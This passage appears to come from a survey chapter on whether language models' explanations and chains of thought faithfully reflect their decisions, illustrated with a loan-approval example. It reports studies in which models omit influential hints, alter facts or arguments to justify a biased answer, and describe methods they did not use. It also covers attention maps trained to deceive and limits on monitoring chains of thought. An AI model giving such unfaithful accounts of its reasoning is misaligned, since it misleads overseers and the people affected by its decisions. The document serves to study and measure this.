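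Models differed widely in how often they acknowledged the hint. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9 percent of the cases and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash in only 39.7 percent. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they acknowledged the hint in 56.3 and 81.0 percent of the cases. A single model's rate also depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4 percent of the hints about the grading system but 24.2 percent of those about the professor.

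Some of these differences come from the judge. Young also used a second method, which counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained certain phrases and sent only the remaining cases to three other language models. The overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, the rate for the professor's hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 percent, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh to first among the 12 models. The gap for the professor's hint is probably so large because models often mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase-matching method counts such a mention as faithful, while the Sonnet judge does so only if the argument relies on it. If the lender's system wrote "the applicant lives in Northgate" in its summary of the file and then gave her debts as the reason, the first method would count the explanation as faithful and the Sonnet judge would not.

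These rates depend so much on a study's design that a single figure for how faithful DeepSeek-R1 is would mean very little. The model acknowledged 39 percent of the hints in the Anthropic study, 59 percent in Chua and Evans's and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed in the meantime. He also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which the same model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

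### What reaches the final answer

Users often see a model's final answer without its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer | Share of cases |
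|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, a hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The rate was highest for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash, at 94.7 percent. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B came next, with hint words in its reasoning in 93 percent of its 819 cases and in none of its final answers.

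The data don't establish Young's suggestion that the models recognize the hint internally and suppress it in their answers. The prompt asked the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so a short answer may omit the hint for the same reason it omits everything else. The reasoning is usually much longer, often thousands of words, and some of the search words, such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", are so common that they could appear there without referring to the hint. The count of final answers with no hint words is still useful to a lender that shows its staff only a short justification, because the count doesn't depend on why the hint is missing.

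### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models behave the same way without a planted hint by reversing ordinary questions. They asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. In a separate conversation, they asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The model wrote that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in any meaningful sense, and again answered no.

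Each explanation might seem reasonable on its own, but no single rule for comparing places supports both. The model also answered no too regularly for it to be an accident: in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Arcuschin and colleagues think the model leaned towards "no" for questions of this form and produced arguments to fit that answer.

Their dataset contains 4,834 such pairs, comparing things like the release dates of films and the lengths of books. They tested 15 frontier models, along with a model that had received no training to follow instructions, and collected ten responses to each question. To count as unfaithful, a pair had to meet strict conditions:

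- The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of the same kind had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it usually got wrong had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The rate was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 13.49 percent of pairs, and next highest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 7.42 percent. It was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

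The last figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. With the short budget of 1,024 tokens, the model gave at least one response without a clear yes or no to 27 percent of the questions, often because it said it lacked information. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5 percent, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. On some questions, the model invented grounds for an answer when it reasoned for longer, though it had declined to answer with the short budget.

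The explanations most often replaced the real reason with altered facts. A model might give a film one release date when asked whether it came out later than another film, and a different date when the question was reversed, so that the answer stayed the same. In other cases, as with the river, the model kept the facts but changed its argument. Less often, it reasoned identically both times but failed to reverse the answer.

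Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that altered facts allow a more innocent interpretation. The wording of a question may affect which date the model recalls, and the model may then reason faithfully from the wrong date. In the typical model, 52 percent of the unfaithful pairs involved altered facts without a switch of argument, so differences in recall could explain up to about half of them. Recall can't explain the 18 percent in which the argument changed and the facts did not. The researchers also found that they could partly predict a model's leaning from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. This supports their interpretation, though they call the evidence preliminary.

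Ambiguous questions were another possible source of error. Before the researchers improved their filter for them, the rates of unfaithful pairs ranged from 3.2 to 19.6 percent, so ambiguity had caused a good part of the apparent unfaithfulness. They estimate that about 2 percent of the remaining questions are still ambiguous. That is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for the most faithful models, so the tiny differences between those models probably mean nothing. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13 percent is much too high for ambiguity to explain, and it barely changed when the researchers varied the randomness of its responses.

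These rates are far lower than Young's, partly because the two studies use different denominators. Young's models failed to acknowledge the hint in about 30 percent of the cases where it had changed their answer. Those failures make up about 10 percent of all runs with a text hint. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the many on which a model had no leaning to disclose. Even with the same denominator, unacknowledged influence seems rarer on ordinary questions than on questions with a misleading hint.

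The same paper also covers correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* a certain equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single set of values for *n* = 2, found that it did not work and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the text showed no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. Close reading would expose this kind of explanation, but the argument about the river looks sound until someone asks the reverse question.

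### How a model adds 36 and 59

All of these experiments infer the basis of a decision from changes in a model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic published work on *circuit tracing*, which tries to follow the computation itself. In one example, a Claude model added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got this answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

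This is a very clear case of a reasonable but unfaithful explanation. The answer is correct and the method described is valid. No hint misled the model, and it had nothing to gain by concealing its method. The simplest account is that it learned to add in one way and learned to describe addition from people's descriptions. The Hendricks bird system had the same gap between the process that made its decisions and the one that generated its explanations.

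*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, also describes a mathematics example in which Claude starts with the number the calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead to it. The written steps run forwards, so they don't show that Claude worked backwards.

Tracing gives more direct evidence than a hint does, but it relies on a simplified stand-in for the model and captures only part of the computation. Researchers have also applied it to only a few examples, so it can show that such explanations occur but not how common they are.

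### Is silence about a hint a false account?

The main objection to the hint studies is that an explanation can leave something out without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the studies confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since a few sentences have to omit most of a model's computation. They say the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful to know but isn't the same as whether its explanation matches its reasoning.

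They first reproduced the usual result. Three fairly small models answered questions that came with one of three hints: a professor's opinion, a data tag, or black squares marking one of the options. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, its chain of thought did not mention the hint in at least 80 percent of cases. Other faithfulness tests gave different results for many of these cases, and for more than half of them in some models.

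Zaman and Srivastava then sampled 128 responses to each question, instead of one. If a model omits the hint only because its explanation is compressed, they reasoned, some of the other responses should mention it. Suppose *n* of the responses switch to the hinted answer and *c* of these mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* responses drawn from them mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

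Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 90 percent at *k* = 16 for Gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. With the data tag and the black squares, it hardly rose for any model.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention rises with *k* for any model that ever mentions the hint. A model that mentioned it at random in 13 percent of its responses would have about an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every hint, but the growth would differ between hints if the model mentioned professors more often than data tags. More importantly, the lender's staff read one explanation of each refusal, so it would not help them much to know that one of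 15 others would have mentioned Northgate.

Their second argument is stronger. They used *causal mediation analysis* to find out whether a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint still carries its influence. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the two effects are, on average over the questions:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

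indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" means the chain of thought the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10 percent without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 40 percent, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If removing the hint but keeping the hinted reasoning raises it to 35 percent, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points.

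For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three datasets. The text therefore helped to produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards, even when it did not mention the professor. The direct effect was usually larger for the data tag, which reveals the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares.

This answers the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. It also corrects the assumption that the bias in Turpin's experiments must have bypassed the chain of thought because it wasn't mentioned there. But it doesn't make the explanation a good guide to the decision. If a model emphasizes missed payments more for people in Northgate, the analysis would find an indirect effect, but the applicant still wouldn't learn that a different address would have changed the result. Omitting a hint that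 reverses an answer is more serious than omitting one of many small influences.

Zaman and Srivastava report that the language model they used to decide whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint was unreliable. It agreed with their manual labels 80 percent of the time, mostly because mentions were rare. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the actual mentions. Their conclusions held when they repeated their comparison with other faithfulness tests on cases where no word of the hint appeared.

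### Did the hint change the answer?

Omitting a hint is a fault in an explanation only if the hint affected the answer. Most of the studies infer this from a change in the answer, but as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and removing a comma can change a prediction. Some answers would therefore have changed without the hint, and in those cases a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate.

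Young's data give a rough idea of how much this could matter. His sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options, and 186 of 5,976 answers, or about 3 percent, changed to it. If 3 percent of answers would have moved to the hinted option whatever the hint, these accidental cases would make up only about 6 percent of the changes after the hint about the stolen answer key, but nearly 30 percent of those after the hint about an earlier conversation. If none of them mentioned the hint, the true rate of acknowledgement for the earlier conversation would be about 50 percent rather than 35.5. It would still be the lowest of the five, though by much less. Running each question several times without a hint would measure the rate of accidental changes, which is only a guess here.

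Arcuschin and colleagues did something similar for their reversed questions. They collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, and on average 76 percent of those pairs still qualified. The other quarter or so had therefore met the conditions partly by luck.

### Are planted hints a fair test?

A hint that gives away the letter of an answer is an unusual influence because it is irrelevant to the subject, appears in plain words and can be used without any reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, prefers to think of a chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but objects to the conclusion that the text is useless for monitoring. It argues that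 most safety analyses may not need a chain of thought to be faithful in every situation, and its experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

The argument is reasonable for a long task that a model can't complete without writing out its reasoning. It is weaker for the lender's model, which can apply the debt limit or notice an address without a scratchpad. Loan decisions of this kind are more like the hint experiments than METR's hard tasks. The influence of an address would also be harder to find than that of a planted hint, because nobody at the lender knows to look for it.

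## Do people's ratings of explanations track faithfulness?

In the lender's numerical model, a verdict of "reasonable" was weak evidence that an explanation was faithful, but that model used invented rates. Several studies have measured both plausibility and faithfulness, or something close to faithfulness, for the same explanations from real language models.

### Plausible explanations and correct predictions

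Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked whether an explanation helps people predict how a model will answer related questions. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation is coherent and factually accurate, but it misleads readers about how the model answers such questions.

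The researchers define an explanation's *precision* as the share of related questions on which readers correctly predict the model's answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which explained their answers either beforehand, in a chain of thought, or afterwards. The models answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset that requires several steps of factual reasoning, and picked the better of two replies to a post. For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. For StrategyQA, crowdworkers then decided what answer the explanation implied for each related question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. Precision on StrategyQA ranged from 76.8 to 83.9 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

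People also rated how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and its logic. Each question had four explanations, one from each combination of model and method, so Chen and colleagues could check whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. Plausibility and precision were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. Two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so the raters agreed to some extent about what was plausible.

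Noise in the measurements is unlikely to explain this. Even if the precision scores were much noisier than the ratings, with a reliability of 0.2, correcting for noise in both would raise the correlation only to about 0.04. A better objection is that the four explanations were too similar. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, and people would probably find many of those explanations implausible too. Ratings may therefore identify very bad explanations but not differences among ordinary ones. Precision is also not quite the same as faithfulness, because an explanation could predict a model's answers well without describing how the model reached them.

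### Agreement with human highlights

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, are more favourable to self-explanations. They asked four open-weight models (two versions of Llama, plus Mistral and Mixtral) to classify texts and then mark the words that supported the answer. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to find signs of forced labour in news articles. They compared the words the models marked with those marked by people and those chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post-hoc method that traces the score for an answer back through the network to the input words.

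They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of marks agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they are identical:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if a person and a model each mark 30 percent of the words at random, they will agree on 58 percent of them. If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52.

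On the English film reviews, agreement (kappa) between people and the models' own explanations was between 0.53 and 0.60 for three of the models and between 0.32 and 0.35 for Mixtral. Agreement between people and LRP was mostly close to 0. Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the words each explanation marked and measuring how much the model's probability for its answer fell. The two kinds of explanation did about equally well, and which one did better depended on the task and the model.

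Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for this kind of task. But their result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use agreement with people as a sign of faithfulness. Replacing LRP with self-explanations raised agreement from almost nothing to a moderate level, while faithfulness stayed roughly the same.

Masking the words people had marked worked about as well as masking those from either method. The annotators had never seen the models, so their marks can only have been faithful because the models relied on much the same words as people do. That is plausible for film reviews, where the models were right at least 85 percent of the time in English. The researchers also asked for an explanation only when the answer was correct. If a model had relied on something like the applicant's district, a highlight that an underwriter would choose could not have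 passed the masking test.

On the forced-labour articles, agreement was lowest for an indicator on which the models were right 39 to 65 percent of the time (kappa 0.06 to 0.16) and highest for one on which each model was right 90 percent of the time (0.24 to 0.44). Evaluation coupling would produce this pattern, but four indicators are too few to establish it. The comparison with LRP is also flawed, because the words with the most influence were usually in the instructions given to the model, which the annotators had no reason to mark.

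Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The highlights the models produced largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process, as Agarwal and colleagues had argued a year earlier. Randl and colleagues think these highlights are the model's guesses at an explanation, based on its training data. Their result is compatible with Brandl and Eberle's, since a highlight can be as faithful as one from LRP and still not be very faithful.

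### Explanations that describe a change

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check. If the loan system writes that it would have approved the van buyer had her debt payments been $1,000 a month, the lender can enter that figure in her application and run the system again. If the system still refuses her because of her address, the explanation is *invalid*, however sensible it seemed.

Randl and colleagues found that models' counterfactual explanations are often plausible without being valid in this sense. They propose having the model write many varied candidates, then checking them and keeping one that changes the model's answer. The reader can rely on this check instead of judging faithfulness from the wording. On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed. The group had already recommended checking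 explanations individually in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024).

A valid explanation can still be uninformative. The loan system could write that it would have approved an applicant with no debts and an income of $20,000 a month. Even if that is true, the reader learns little about where the limit lies. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a trade-off between validity and keeping the change small. The models it tested did not try to predict their own answers while writing the explanations, and telling them to do so did not help significantly.

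Plausibility and faithfulness can also move in opposite directions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), prompting the models with a rationale produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people had marked, but these edits were less likely to change the model's decision. Larger models improved on both measures. More plausible explanations therefore tend to be more faithful when small models are compared with large ones, but less faithful when these prompts are compared on the same model. The lender is making the second kind of comparison when it adjusts a prompt until its underwriters like the explanations.

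### What readers conclude

Ratings show how readers feel about an explanation, while other studies have looked at what readers then believe or do. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues altered attention maps, which show how much weight a network gives each word. They trained networks to give very little visible weight to words that reveal gender while still using those words to make predictions. The altered maps misled people into thinking that a biased model did not rely on gender. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that misleading explanations could lead people to trust an untrustworthy model for bail decisions.

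These explanations were built to deceive, so they show that people can be fooled, but not how often. Experts can also misjudge explanations that weren't designed to mislead them. Kaur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), found that data scientists trusted standard explanation tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2020 that people's opinions of explanations did not predict how well they made decisions using those explanations.

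*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured both the confidence and the accuracy of people's predictions. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

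Hong and Roth interpret this as a modest benefit. With 700 predictions in each phase, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance, and some of it could come from practice, since the explanations came in the second phase. The gain in confidence is much larger. If the lender's underwriters reacted the same way, they would feel much surer about how the system treats applicants but would know hardly any more about it.

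The volunteers' notes suggest that they did better when the explanation stated a criterion that the model used and that applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a convincing detail misled them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

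These results concern GPT-4, which is now an old model. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can follow the chains of thought of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. To find what caused a given sentence in a chain of thought, they removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the given sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as a cause. Eighty people with university degrees then picked the cause from four candidates, and they could see what the model had written when the cause was removed.

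Participants chose the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. Taking longer did not help, and neither did a scientific education or familiarity with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was the right one only 40 percent of the time. Participants scored 37.8 percent with DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent with Qwen3, which is worse than guessing.

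One question shows why the task is so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The candidates included an earlier sentence containing that figure and the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The remark was the correct choice, because without it the model began a different sentence. The model could still get the figure from the original problem after the earlier sentence was removed.

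The experiment shows that readers cannot tell from the text alone which sentences a model used to produce the next one, and that agreement between readers is poor evidence that they are right. It does not show that people misunderstand 71 percent of a model's reasoning, because it tests only what determines the next sentence. The models could solve all of these primary-school problems, so the final answers may not have depended on either candidate.

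### Do language models make better judges?

Having people read explanations is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. This works well for some tasks. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as much as people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.486 compared with 0.504). The researchers also used GPT-4 instead of human readers on the task with pairs of replies, where people agreed less.

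Judging faithfulness is a different task, because the judge may need information that isn't in the text. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues compared 11 methods of detecting unfaithful chains of thought. Some changed the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, some examined the model's probabilities, and two asked a language model to judge the text. One of these two got the best score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

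The methods were scored against labels from two experts, who read more than 1,000 chains of thought and marked each one faithful or unfaithful based on visible signs, such as skipped steps and one-sided reasoning. The benchmark therefore measures how well each method agrees with people who read the same text. If a chain of thought looked flawless but had no effect on the answer, the experts would probably call it faithful. An intervention test that detected the problem would then score worse on that example than a judge that missed it. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the visible signs match the models' actual decision processes.

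The experts' labels may also have been influenced by whether the model's answer was correct. They called 52 percent of the chains of thought with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23 percent of those with correct answers. Models may rationalize more when they are wrong, as Shen and colleagues suggest for questions that require specialist knowledge. But a reader is also more likely to notice a skipped step when it leads to a mistake, and we can't tell from the labels how much each effect contributed to the difference.

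Even by this standard, the judges did worse on the stronger models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge that assessed whole chains of thought had an F1 score of 76.1 for Qwen2.5-7B but 52.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 50.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues think the stronger models' unfaithful reasoning is more convincing.

*C2-Faith* (2026) plants errors in mathematical reasoning and deletes steps from it, so the researchers know exactly what a judge should find and don't have to rely on experts' impressions. The ranking of judges depended on the task. However, the benchmark counts reasoning as unfaithful if a step doesn't follow from what came before, even when the model did reason that way. Its scores therefore measure how well a judge can check an argument.

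Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead tested judges against measurements of the model's behaviour. They stopped a chain of thought after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is:

importance = p(original answer, continuing after the step) − p(original answer, continuing before the step)

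In a geometry problem, one step that raised the possibility of an error left this probability unchanged. A very similar later step raised it from about 52 to 94 percent, because the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point. The two steps look equally important to a reader.

The researchers called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, on mathematics problems, fewer than 3 percent of steps were consequential. Four Qwen models then read the text and rated the steps. Larger judges did better than guessing, but even the best scored only between a ninth and a sixth of the *noise ceiling*, the score the researchers' own measurements would get if half of the samples were used to predict the other half.

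Training the judges on measured examples helped, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. Each trained judge picked out the 0.5 percent of steps it considered most important. For wrong answers, 55 to 60 percent of those steps were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61 percent. For correct answers, only 8 to 16 percent were, with a ceiling of 72 percent. The success with wrong answers may be partly superficial, because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer. For correct answers, the text seems to contain little information about which steps mattered. Correct decisions are also the harder case for the lender, because nobody looks for a fault behind a correct refusal.

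None of these judges was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger one might do better. Importance here also differs from logical necessity. If a model calculates a sum correctly every time it starts again, the step that contains the sum has no measured importance, even though the answer requires it. But the judges struggled mainly because steps with similar wording had very different effects, and reading more carefully might not overcome that.

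A judge may need to see more than the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a conversation and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They had made the edit and sampled new responses, so they knew the answer. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in 1 of 30.

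Some judges could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or as a list of active features. None of the tools helped Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judge better than they did from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, the researchers found an explicit statement of this kind in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit mattered. They did not let the judges edit the prompt or alter the model's activity, because that could have revealed the result directly.

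A language model is not a reliable stand-in for a human reader. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, but raised people's accuracy by only two. The model judges could decline to make a prediction, so they may have improved partly by guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, model and human predictions matched only about 60 percent of the time. A developer who tested explanations only on language models would greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

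### The dispute over plausibility

If ratings do not measure faithfulness, researchers could stop collecting them or use them for something else. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *The XAI alignment problem* that explanations should not be evaluated or trained for plausibility. They reason that most users assume an explanation truthfully reports how the system decided. If developers select explanations for plausibility without checking that they are faithful, a convincing one may persuade a doctor or a judge to accept a wrong recommendation.

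Jin and colleagues also object to aiming for plausibility when explanations are already faithful. A faithful explanation can only become more like a human one if the model decides more like a human, which may make it less accurate. This change doesn't make the model more transparent, because the explanation already showed how it worked. It could also remove one reason for wanting an explanation, which is to learn about evidence that people had not considered.

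People may rate an explanation more highly when it leaves out something relevant. In their own research with neurosurgeons, the surgeons looked at heat maps that explained how an AI system had graded brain tumours. They preferred maps that missed some of the relevant regions to maps that highlighted regions they considered irrelevant, which they found confusing. If underwriters have the same preference, they will rate an explanation that leaves out the applicant's address higher than one that includes it.

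The argument for plausibility is that people have to use explanations. Chen and colleagues point out that a list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a person, so they measure what readers can predict. Brandl and Eberle count both faithfulness and agreement with human annotators as qualities of a good explanation. Explanations can also help people judge the answer itself, as Kühn and Birk argued for lathe plans and Schuff and colleagues found for HotpotQA.

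Much of this is compatible with Jin and colleagues' position, because they distinguish the form of an explanation from its content. They want explanations in a form that people can understand, and suggest adding to a heat map a description of what is special about the region it highlights. They object to requiring that the system give the same reasons a person would. Both sides could therefore accept ratings of an explanation's clarity, as long as nobody mistook them for a measure of faithfulness. They still disagree about scores like Brandl and Eberle's kappa, which are higher when an explanation has the same content as a human one.

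Jin and colleagues would use plausibility only to help users know when to rely on a system. They want explanations to look plausible when the decision is good and implausible when it is bad. Suppose the loan system is right 80 percent of the time. If 90 percent of its explanations look plausible whether or not it is right, seeing a plausible explanation leaves the chance of a correct answer at 80 percent. If only 30 percent of the explanations for wrong answers look plausible, and the figure for right answers stays at 90 percent, the chance rises to 92 percent. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would also pass this test, which is why Jin and colleagues require truthfulness separately.

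### Checking an answer and learning how the system reached it

The dispute is easier to settle once we know what the reader wants from the explanation. If an underwriter only wants to know whether refusing the van buyer's loan follows the lender's policy, it doesn't matter that the network based the refusal on the address, because the explanation has pointed her to the right evidence and she can check the answer herself.

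*State over Tokens* (2025) makes the same distinction for chains of thought. The text can present a valid path to the solution that isn't the path the model took. A mathematician who wants a proof needs only a valid path and can judge it by reading, but someone who wants to know whether the model will solve the next problem in the same way needs to know the path it took.

An explanation's plausibility is a good guide to whether the answer is right only if the reader can check the explanation's claims. An underwriter can check them against the applicant's file, but an applicant who reads that her "overall risk profile" is too high cannot. Even true claims can mislead if they are one-sided. An explanation might cite two missed payments and leave out six years in the same job, and someone who checked only what it cited would find nothing wrong. To learn whether explanations help people judge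 answers, it would be more informative to ask people to verify answers, including wrong ones, than to ask whether an explanation seems convincing.

The explanation that helped the underwriter confirm the refusal would also mislead the van buyer about what she needs to change. If she believes it and pays off some of her debts, the network will still refuse her because of her address.

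## How can an explanation be tested separately from the system's performance?

The lender can test an explanation without deciding whether the refusal was right. "Declined because payments on existing debt take up 45 percent of monthly income" implies that the van buyer's debts affected the result. Someone at the lender can lower the debts in her application, run the network again and see whether the decision changes. This test compares the explanation with the network's behaviour, not with the lender's policy, so an explanation can pass or fail whether or not the system makes good decisions.

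Researchers have built many tests on this idea. They differ in what they change and what they leave alone.

| Test | What the researchers change | What stays the same | What they expect if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The input, by deleting parts of it | Model and explanation | Deleting the marked parts makes the answer less likely |
| Counterfactual edits | A word or concept in the input | Model | The new explanation mentions the change if it affected the answer |
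| Edited reasoning | The chain of thought | Model and question | The answer depends on what the reasoning says |
| Unlearning | The model's weights | Question | Removing the content of a step changes the answer |
| Attribution agreement | Parts of the input | Model | The same parts influence the answer and the explanation |
| Simulatability | Whether an observer sees the explanation | Model and questions | The observer predicts the model better with it |

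### What the tests assume

In 2020, researchers had no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore worked out what the existing tests took for granted, and found three assumptions:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions.
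- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.
- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. This is what allows a highlight or heat map to be faithful.

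Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether these assumptions are true, and each has exceptions. If every address in Northgate has the same postcode, a network that relies on the district and one that relies on the postcode make identical decisions for different reasons. Applicants with debts at 39.9 and 40.1 percent of income are very similar, but the same rule approves one and refuses the other. If missed payments count against an applicant only when her debts are high, the contributions of missed payments and debts are not independent.

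The assumptions are also more useful for exposing unfaithful explanations than for confirming faithful ones, because a single counterexample can disprove faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs.

### Deleting parts of the input

Erasure relies on the linearity assumption. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* describes two measures from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Write *x* for the input, *r* for the part that the explanation marks and *p* for the probability that the model gives to its own original answer:

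comprehensiveness = p(answer | x) − p(answer | x without r)

sufficiency = p(answer | x) − p(answer | r alone)

A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score close to zero. FARM applied the first idea to whole sentences.

Suppose the network gives the van buyer's refusal a probability of 0.90. The table compares two highlights, with invented numbers.

| Highlight | Probability of refusal without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of refusal from it alone | Sufficiency |
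|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pays $1,350 a month on existing debts" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| "Northgate" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

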